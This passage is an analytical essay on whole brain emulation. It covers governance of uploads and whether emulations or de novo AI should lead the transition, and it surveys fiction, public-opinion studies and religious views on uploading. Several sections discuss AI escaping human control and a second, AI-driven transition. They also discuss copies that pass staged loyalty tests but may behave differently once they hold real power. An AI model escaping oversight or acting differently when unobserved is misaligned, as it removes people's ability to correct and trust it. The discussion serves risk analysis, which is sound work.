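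The law could replace life tenure with fixed terms, counted in calendar years because that is how the public experiences time. A judge appointed for 18 years would leave on the same day whether they ran at ordinary speed or a thousand times faster. To stop copies from passing an office among themselves, the law would have to treat everyone descended from the same scan as one candidate.

Taxes and term limits would do little about a company that controlled the chips uploads run on. Regulators could limit any one owner's share of the computing capacity suitable for uploads, or make owners rent it to all customers on the same terms, as many countries require of companies that run electricity grids. These rules would be easier to pass before the first uploads existed, because the people who stood to lose from them would not yet know whether they would be among the first.

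## Would a transition led by emulations go better than one led by artificial minds?

Rules about what uploads may own assume that people can still enforce them. Many AI researchers worry that people won't be able to, because AI far more capable than we are might escape our control. Some have therefore suggested that emulated humans should come first and manage the development of AI.

In an emulation-led transition, copied human minds would be the first to outperform biological humans at most work. They would then decide whether and how to build de novo AI, which doesn't copy any particular brain. In an AI-led transition, which most forecasters expect, de novo AI would reach that point first.

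### The case for emulations

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk that drew on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us. Designing a powerful AI that would keep us around is therefore like threading a needle, whereas a copied person already has human values. She thought emulations would probably improve our chances, but was unsure whether anyone could make them come first. The case depends on these premises:

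- emulations start with human values, so nobody has to program them in;
- their motives are familiar, so we can roughly predict what they will do;
- a brain is hard to improve, so emulations would gain power more slowly than AI;
- somebody could copy trustworthy people and set them to work on making AI safe.

A faithful emulation would have human values, but an emulation could be useful without being faithful enough to preserve them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, copying someone's values may take more accuracy than copying their ability to work. For example, an upload could program as well as the original person but be slightly less moved by other people's distress. Modellers may also fill gaps in their knowledge by training the missing parts until the emulation performs well, which makes it more capable but not necessarily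 more human. Even a perfect copy would have human faults, and Bostrom doubts that human nature is a desirable template.

What we know about human motives comes from people who live in one body, among rough equals, and can't edit their own minds. An upload with a thousand copies of itself would be in a position nobody has ever been in. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy under those conditions. It also predicts that researchers will have tested and inspected language models far more thoroughly than any emulation.

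Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can safely change it. But she concedes that people could improve it by trial and error, as evolution did. A laboratory could alter a million copies of an emulation in different ways and keep the best. If one alteration in 10,000 helped, the laboratory would find a hundred improvements, but it would do terrible harm to the other copies. The premise that brains are hard to improve is therefore most secure while emulations are too expensive to run in such numbers.

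To show what trusted copies could do, Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. With a lead like that, emulations running 1,000 times faster than people could do 4,000 years of safety work. At the more realistic five times human speed, they could do 20 years of work, which would still be valuable, though they would have to wait for experiments that can't be sped up. A rival who stole the emulations' files would also get the whole team at once.

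She adds that faster computers would also speed up the uploads, so computing power would grow no faster relative to their thinking. This would help them keep track of their AI experiments. But cheaper computing alone would not be enough, because the chips would also have to run each upload faster.

### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicted that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. Such groups can experiment on their own members and discard the failures. They can also protect a valuable improvement without going to court. Ordinary uploads with a profitable new skill might copy themselves until their wages collapsed, while members of a superorganism would limit their numbers and spend the profit on further research.

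Shulman thinks some people would already accept this kind of deletion. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the survey didn't ask about dying so that a sibling copy could carry on. But a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so repeatedly if other copies of her could continue her projects.

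Loyalty could even come from selfishness. Suppose Irene cares only about her own future selves and makes two copies of herself. If each copy cares only about itself, they may fight over what she leaves them. She would do better to make each copy care about the other as much as about itself.

Shulman expects superorganisms to take risks in war that individuals would refuse. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss like its everyday deletions and make new copies once it had rebuilt its hardware. Attacking is less tempting if the retaliation also destroys the factories that make chips, since each copy might need 20,000 chips.

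The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Rival states could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could send only short public messages, with no room for hidden codes, and their operators would regularly restore them to a saved state so they couldn't carry secrets home. Shulman thinks such teams could enforce treaties and eventually unite the superorganisms into a singleton, a single power with no serious rivals. A singleton could prevent dangerous arms races, but it could also be a permanent tyranny in which a loyal copy watches every resident.

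All of this is theoretical, and it assumes that loyalty tests work. A copy that passed every staged test might behave differently once it had real power, and in that case all the other copies probably would too.

AI would face similar pressures. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) discussed copyable programs in general. Companies already run many identical copies of an AI model and stop them when a task is done, so the model doesn't need to evolve a willingness to be deleted. Cooperation between copies is therefore a danger with both AI and emulations, but emulations would also have human ambition.

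### How suddenly they could arrive

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the common argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why it matters whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If software comes last, chips will have been getting cheaper for years, so the makers can immediately run many copies. Sandberg calls this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

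The same applies to emulations. The 2026 memo cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100 equivalents, that supply could run 2,000 emulations if it were used for nothing else. If the supply grew a thousandfold before the neuroscience was ready, two million emulations could start work soon after the first one succeeded. Running at five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as ten million people.

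Sandberg therefore suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience, to make emulations possible before the overhang grew too large. He admitted that researchers might still get stuck on the neuroscience. That now seems likely, since no one has managed to emulate even a worm, despite having enough computing power to do it.

His argument also doesn't fully apply to today's AI. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so its makers can run many copies as soon as training ends, even if a lack of hardware had been holding development back. An emulation made from a scan might not need a comparable training run, so if emulations had arrived early, they might have spread more slowly than AI.

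### Leakage into AI research

Attempts to emulate a brain could produce dangerous AI first. Bostrom thinks research on emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without reproducing any person's mind. He thinks this would probably be bad. Such an AI could be powerful without having a human's values, and its makers might not understand it well.

A forum essay goes further and argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author expects partial successes to come long before a complete emulation, because some aspects of the brain are much harder to copy than others. A partial success could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron, and AI companies are good at finding uses for such things. By this account, solving nearly all of the problem would be very good, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and most projects that made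 real progress would end up in that range.

The essay considers ways to avoid this. A single project could keep its discoveries secret until it had a working emulation, but the work would take many years and a large staff, so somebody would probably leak it. Researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but in practice they would still test models of small parts, and a method for copying a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex. They could also make an emulation that cannot learn because its synapses never change. The author thinks this would be accurate for perhaps a minute and about as useful as a modern language model.

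AI companies would want such discoveries. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company's plan to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models. According to the company, a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

Neuroscience hasn't given AI much so far, however. The 2026 memo lists 20 major ideas in machine learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original concept of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Its author estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or less than a day for each year until AGI. The pessimistic estimate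 is four days.

That record is consistent with the essay's worry, which is about research much closer to success than anything done so far. Both could be right. Another $100 million might change little today, while a project about to emulate a mouse that learns could change a great deal. The effect also depends on which research is funded. The essay allows that research which only maps the brain's connections may do more good than harm. But an upload also needs the update rules, so the safest research would leave the most important part of the problem unsolved.

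### A second transition

Emulations would not remove the risk from AI. Salamon says emulated researchers could build AGI faster than biological ones, so a world of emulations would be unstable unless somebody stopped the research. Bostrom calls the later arrival of AI a second transition.

He gives several reasons why the transition to AI might go better if emulations came first than if biological humans faced AI directly. There would already be many fast minds, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them. If emulations became smarter than we are, they might be better at controlling AI. The group that led in emulation might have enough of a lead to develop AI without rushing.

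But humanity would have to survive both transitions. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the emulation transition has a risk r₁ and the later AI transition a risk r₂, then emulations first is safer only if

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) > 0.8

The 20% is only for illustration. The riskier the emulation transition, the more emulations have to reduce the risk from AI:

| Risk from emulations | Highest risk from AI at which the plan still helps |
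|---|---|
| 2% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 5.9% |

Leakage makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the emulation transition carries a 5% risk and emulations then halve the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, for a total risk of 14.5%. Suppose also that trying to make emulations could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which carries a 30% risk. If the chance of producing neuromorphic AI exceeded about 35%, the attempt would be worse than doing nothing.

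Rivalry could raise every number in this calculation. A slow transition gives people more time to react, but it also lets competitors catch up, and Bostrom thinks a world with several competing powers would probably be worse. A country that banned experiments on copies might fall behind one that allowed them. Shulman thinks countries might then drop their bans or have a rival's values imposed on them. At five times human speed, a company with only a six-month lead would gain two and a half years of thinking, and might use that time to extend its lead instead of making AI safe.

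Bostrom concludes that emulations would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that their effect on total risk is unclear. He thinks the case for promoting them is stronger for people who doubt that biological humans can learn to control AI, and weaker for people who worry about neuromorphic AI or competing powers.

### Too late and too expensive

According to the memo, the question will probably never arise, because AGI will come first and emulations will take at least another year or so. By then, AI would do almost any mental work better and more cheaply. At the end of 2026, 1% of the world's AI chips could run 20 emulations at five times human speed, enough to do the thinking of 100 people. The same chips could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model.

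The author is also unconvinced by more specialised uses. AI developers could study an emulation as a working example of human values, but they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about human values from our writing. Still, knowing what people value is different from sharing it, and an emulation might have been a useful example of the difference. Another proposal is to enhance an emulation gradually until it is a superintelligence with human values. But if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making them vastly more intelligent could alter it much more. Everyone else would also have to stop improving AI in the meantime.

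The author therefore sees the best case for emulation in a worldwide halt to AI development, and estimates what an extra $100 million spent now would achieve in that case. The nine days or so that the memo expects this to save matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before emulations were ready. If it has a chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to make, and the money saves Δ months, then

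chance that the money makes the difference ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is at most about 0.9%, and the author uses 0.3%. The author also gives a 1% chance that the world agrees to a halt and emulations turn out to be useful, both together, and guesses that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

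These are guesses, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If a useful halt were assumed to be ten times as likely, the estimated benefit would be ten times as large. The result also covers only the effect of another $100 million. If a halt lasted for decades, nine days would make no difference, but the emulations might still matter enormously.

The assumption that AI comes first is safer, but not certain. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for human-level AI in a large survey of experts moved 13 years earlier from one edition to the next, and that the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, emulation is so far behind that it would arrive first only if AI were delayed by a long time.

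### If governments stopped AI

If governments stopped AI development before AGI but kept funding neuroscience, emulation would depend on human researchers and today's software. Even Schons's optimistic date for it is in the late 2040s. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years.

A halt that began after AGI but before superintelligence could be much shorter, since AI could help with the tracing and experiments. Governments would have to let AI work on brains while stopping it from working on better AI. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because discoveries about how synapses learn would be useful for both. If those discoveries let someone build powerful AI on a few hidden computers, emulation research could end the halt.

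Emulations would be most valuable if governments were determined to delay powerful AI for decades and biological human researchers still couldn't make it safe. If those researchers were making good progress without emulations, extending the delay would make more sense than adding a second dangerous technology.

### Where each path leads

On the emulation path, most minds might descend from a few hundred people, with biological humans a small minority. On the AI path, if humans keep control, they might remain the only people, with very capable machines working for them. If they lose control, there may eventually be no humans. An accurate emulation is also more likely to be conscious than an AI that only loosely resembles a brain, so if biological humans died out, a future full of emulations would be less likely to lack conscious experience than one full of such AIs.

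Emulations would begin with human aims, but competition could change those aims. Suppose one emulated worker in 1,000 starts with an alteration that makes it 5% more productive but unable to enjoy company. If employers replace all their workers every day, copying each type in proportion to how much it produces, the altered workers would be half the workforce after about 142 days. This could happen without anyone wanting it, as long as each employer prefers slightly more productive workers.

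Shulman warns that such competition could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would both have considered worthless. Emulations spreading through space might also use up most of its resources just to spread faster. AI companies compete too, so AI systems could similarly lose traits that people value. But designers can try to give an AI goals that protect human interests without making it need friendship or rest. An upload's friendships and leisure are part of what makes its life worth living, and an employer saves money by removing them.

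Biological humans would probably lose most of their wages on either path and depend on their property and the goodwill of more capable minds. Irene's upload would remember holding her nephew as a baby, which is an advantage over a machine with no relatives. But people have often treated weaker groups badly, including people they knew, and uploads would need electricity and chips for themselves. An AI that reliably did what people asked might be better for biological humans than a ruling class of uploads, but one that pursued some other goal could be far worse than either.

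Mistakes would also be hard to correct. A company can withdraw a faulty AI model while people still control the computers, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had already taken control. Withdrawing a faulty line of conscious emulations could mean killing millions of people, and pausing them indefinitely is hardly better, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

### AI first, uploads later

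If people become uploads, AI will most likely have come first and helped to make them. Salamon mentions a version in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations, which then help to build more advanced AI. The uploads would have important work to do in that version, but not if superintelligence came first, because the world wouldn't need their labour.

The standing of uploads would depend mainly on who controlled the AI by then. If people still did, uploads would have whatever rights those people gave them. If the AI was in control, uploads would have only what its goals happened to allow.

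An upload with no job could live on income from property. Suppose Irene leaves $50,000 in a fund that grows as fast as the economy. If AI makes the economy a thousand times larger, her fund will be worth $50 million. If AI also cuts the cost of running an upload to a thousandth of what it was, to $350,000 a year, a 3% annual return would pay for four copies of her. She would need a trustee who outlasted the transition and courts that still recognised the trust.

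Uploads might also matter because of whose judgement they represent. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a long time deciding what it values before doing anything irreversible. Uploads could take part for centuries, though the memo leaves open whether they would be useful for this. Their judgement would carry more weight if they came from many different people than if they were copies of a few. Some might want to enhance themselves to keep up with the AI, but if Irene changed that much, she might no longer represent people like her.

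This path also weakens one argument for hurrying. People alive today may die before advanced technology can save them, which gives them a personal reason to want it soon. If brain preservation works, Irene could wait in storage while other people developed AI without rushing.

An emulated person would have to trust whoever woke her. An AI that had worked out the update rules could make her slightly more content or obedient, and she might never notice. Independent researchers would need to check the method against living people's behaviour, but this would protect her only if the researchers could still understand what the AI had done.

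## How have fiction, religion and public opinion received uploading?

Novelists worked out many of the consequences of uploading before researchers did. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people credit the idea to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956). The people of Clarke's city, Diaspar, live for about a thousand years, then edit their memories and go into storage in a central computer, which makes new bodies for them many thousands of years later. Only about one citizen in a hundred is alive at any time. Clarke treated a mind as information that a machine could keep. He also saw a drawback in the same people returning again and again, which is that the city has hardly changed in a billion years.

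### Copies with owners

Greg Egan has written about who controls a copied mind. The Copies in his novel *Permutation City* (1994) run at best 17 times slower than real time. Rich Copies pay for the fastest computing, and poor ones run even slower. The book opens with a Copy who wakes up, regrets the experiment and tries to end his own existence, but his original has disabled the command. In Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), a new mind in a software community gains citizenship as soon as it becomes aware of itself, and nobody can then alter it without its consent. The rule also protects minds that never had a biological original.

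In Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), societies run virtual hells to punish the uploaded dead and frighten the living into behaving. Two academics enter one to collect evidence against it, and only one gets out. Respectable politicians maintain the hells as public policy and argue that morals would collapse without them.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about Miguel Acevedo, the first person whose brain scan runs successfully. He agrees to the scan but loses control of the file, and companies around the world copy it for labour because the copies wake up cheerful and willing to help. The article describes this in flat, technical prose, with no sign that its imaginary author sees anything wrong. The title refers to a photograph of a *Playboy* model that engineers used for decades to test image software.

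Television has brought these ideas to far more people. In "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of *Black Mirror*, a technician forces a copy of a woman to run her house by making it experience six months with nothing to do, while only moments pass for him. In "San Junipero" (2016), another episode, a dying woman hesitates to join a pleasant afterlife because her daughter died before it existed and her husband refused it.

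The comedy *Upload* (2020–2025) focuses on the cost of living in a digital afterlife. The poorest residents get two gigabytes of data a month and freeze when they use it up. In the animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), based on stories by Ken Liu, a company secretly puts a dead engineer's upload to work. Uploads in the series also deteriorate as they run, much as a real one might if its update rules were slightly wrong.

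### What researchers borrowed, and what stories get wrong

Some borrowings from fiction, such as Egan's "sideloading", are only names. Elon Musk was using Banks's term "neural lace" for a brain implant around the time he founded Neuralink. In Banks's *Surface Detail*, a neural lace records a woman's mind, so she can be brought back to life after she is murdered. Neuralink's implant cannot record a mind.

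In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005) to question whether uploading could ever save the person who pays for it. In the novel, Jake Sullivan has a dangerous brain condition and pays to have his mind copied into an android. The android leaves to live Jake's life, and the biological Jake finds that he is still in the clinic with the same condition.

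Many stories hide this problem by showing a mind that moves. In the film *Chappie* (2015), a dying man's mind passes from his body into a robot. In *Upload*, the scanner destroys the head of the hero, Nathan, so viewers have only one of him to follow. The game *Soma* (2015) handles the problem more carefully. Its hero, Simon, thinks of each copying as a coin toss that decides which body he will wake up in, but each time one Simon stays where he was and another begins somewhere else. At the end he helps to send a copy of himself into space and is furious to find himself still at the bottom of the sea.

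Stories also exaggerate what computers could do. At the end of "White Christmas", a policeman leaves a copy of a prisoner running at a thousand years a minute, about 526 million times human speed. At that speed, light would travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in the time available to compute one step of a detailed emulation. Because the same actor usually plays the original and the upload, viewers rarely see the small faults in temperament that a real upload might have.

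### Who approves of uploading?

The best-known experiments on attitudes to uploading also began with a story. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) adapted a scenario of Moravec's in which a scientist sends tiny machines into his brain to replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged his action, for example by saying whether it should be illegal.

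The table shows how much approval, on a seven-point scale, changed for each extra point on either of two questionnaires. One measured people's interest in science fiction, and the other how much they cared about moral purity, with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue".

| Participants | What varied in the story | Science fiction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, online | nothing | +0.10 | −0.25 |
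| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | whether the mind went into a computer, android, chimpanzee or artificial brain | +0.24 | −0.23 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | whether his heart stopped, and whether the story described his feelings afterwards | +0.29 | −0.27 |
| 303 Finnish students, online | nothing | +0.21 | −0.14 |

In the Finnish studies, a keen reader of science fiction who scored 6 would be about one point more approving than someone who scored 2. None of the changes to the story made a detectable difference, but only about 40 people read each version in the first library study, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, approved less, while disgust at germs and dirt made no difference.

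Nobody has a good explanation for the link with sexual disgust. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggested that it might make sense because people cannot have biological children with an upload. He later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his team kept finding the link but still could not explain it.

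The link with science fiction is also hard to interpret. Stories may make uploading seem less strange, or people who like strange technology may seek out the stories. *The shallow of your smile*, a study of software that alters people's voices, found that science fiction fans were slightly more accepting of that software too, which suggests they are more open to new technology in general. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either "San Junipero" or "White Christmas" and then compare their views on uploading.

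Laakasuo and colleagues also conclude that people see uploading as a way to extend life, not as suicide. The evidence for this is weak. Anxiety about death predicted approval at first, but the effect faded once they accounted for disgust. They say that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, but they also say that higher scores on their scale mean greater acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. In the story participants read, the scientist wakes up in the computer. This assumes he survives, so participants never had to decide whether he had.

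In a later study, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers. They had predicted that psychopathic people would be especially likely to approve of the scientist's decision. That link was weak, so they tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, and found a more robust link. They think this supports the fear that uploading will attract dangerous people. But the simple correlation was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in approval. Approving of a scientist's decision is also different from wanting to be uploaded, let alone wanting to use an upload to gain power.

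### Would people do it?

Thornton and colleagues recruited 128 people online in 2023 and early 2024 and showed them clips from *Upload* and *Soma*. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and many others were unsure. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter had said yes. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The clips may also have influenced the answers, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't seen them.

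Participants ranked being there for loved ones after death far above the other 12 benefits listed. Their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, followed by life losing its meaning. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. When asked to choose between living forever and living for a fixed extra term whose length they could set, 41% preferred the fixed term, over a third preferred immortality, and the rest wanted neither.

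Larger surveys have covered related subjects. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center poll that asked a representative sample of Americans about brain chips to improve healthy people's concentration. About two-thirds were worried and wouldn't want one. YouGov's *One in eight Britons are willing to be cryogenically frozen* (2018) reports that 25% of people aged 18 to 24 were willing to be frozen, but only 4% of those aged 65 and over. Older people also tended to disapprove more of uploading in the 2018 studies.

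TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* describes a survey of 3,000 people by a company called EduBrain. A third of millennials, a quarter of Generation Z and 10% of Generation X wanted to preserve themselves using AI, and 27% of Generation Z would preserve their relatives. The article doesn't give the country or the exact questions, and "preserve" could mean anything from a photo album to a talking imitation, so these figures are a poor guide to demand for chatbots of the dead.

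None of these surveys can show how many people would upload, because nobody has had the choice. YouGov's figure implies that over six million British adults would be willing to be frozen, yet only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. Cost explains some of the gap, but most people have also never had to take the decision seriously.

Public opinion can become more favorable once a technology works. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. After the first such baby was born in 1978, more than half said they would use the method if they couldn't otherwise have children. The questions differed, but a healthy baby was presumably more persuasive than any description. A convincing upload might similarly shift opinion, even if it felt nothing.

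### Souls and bodies

Religious belief is a weaker guide to people's views on uploading than one might expect. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) used the same 1,007 people and found that average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among those who didn't believe in an afterlife and 3.91, close to neutral, among those who did. The study grouped all believers together, so it can't show how views differ between religions.

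In *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the Christian think tank Theos, Mladin (2024) rejects uploading as incoherent. He thinks the body is an essential part of the person, because God made it, took on a body himself in Jesus and will raise it from the dead. Thomas Aquinas made a similar point in the thirteenth century, when he wrote that his soul was not him, and that if only his soul were saved, he would not be. Mladin draws on the theologian Brent Waters, who grants that Christians and transhumanists both want release from our present condition. But transhumanists expect to build a better body, while Christians hope to receive one from God.

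Other Christians hold views closer to those of uploading's supporters. Mladin quotes the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, who described the soul as an "information-bearing pattern" in the matter of the body. Kurzweil describes himself in nearly the same way, as a pattern like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks. But Polkinghorne expected God, rather than engineers, to remember the pattern and give it a new body. The Christian Transhumanist Association is more hopeful about technology.

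Buddhists traditionally deny that there is any permanent self to transfer. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. He says that nothing passes from one life to the next, and that the person reborn is neither the same as the one who died nor someone else. The comparison would fit uploading fairly well, except that Buddhists usually think consciousness comes from earlier consciousness, not from matter. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a book of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama allowed that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the machine could support it.

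A Buddhist who thinks uploading is possible may still advise against wanting it, since the Buddha taught in his first sermon that craving for existence causes suffering. James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, supports using technology to improve people but thinks transhumanists should give up their belief in a continuing self.

Jewish thinkers disagree about whether eternal life needs a body. Maimonides believed that God would raise the dead but that the final world to come would have no bodies, while Nahmanides thought it would have them. Discussions of artificial people often start with a story in the Talmud, in which the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. The man can't answer when Zeira speaks to him, so Zeira returns him to dust. Irene's upload could easily answer. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi later ruled that such an artificial person could not count towards the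 ten people needed for public prayer, partly because Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's man if he had any use. Jewish law forbids hastening the death of a dying person, which would rule out scanning Irene destructively while she was alive.

Medieval Muslims argued about a similar question. Avicenna thought that reason could show the soul's survival but not the body's resurrection. Al-Ghazali condemned philosophers who denied that the body would rise, yet he allowed that God might return the soul to a body made of entirely different matter. He argued that the soul makes people who they are, and that their bodies already change between childhood and old age. His argument resembles one for uploading, except that it depends on God returning the soul. The Quran describes the spirit as God's affair, about which people have been given little knowledge, so a Muslim could accept al-Ghazali's argument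 and still doubt that a scanner would capture anything important.

The religious group most enthusiastic about uploading is the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which was founded in 2006 and is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) call it one of the older advocates of uploading. Its members regard science and technology as God-given means of reaching immortality and resurrection. Joseph Smith, who founded Mormonism, taught that spirit is a fine kind of matter, which makes it easier to imagine technology acting on it. But he also taught that God has a body of flesh and bones, and Mormon scripture says that people can have a fullness of joy only when spirit and body are inseparably joined. A Mormon who accepted uploading might therefore regard life on a computer as temporary, to be followed by life in a better body.
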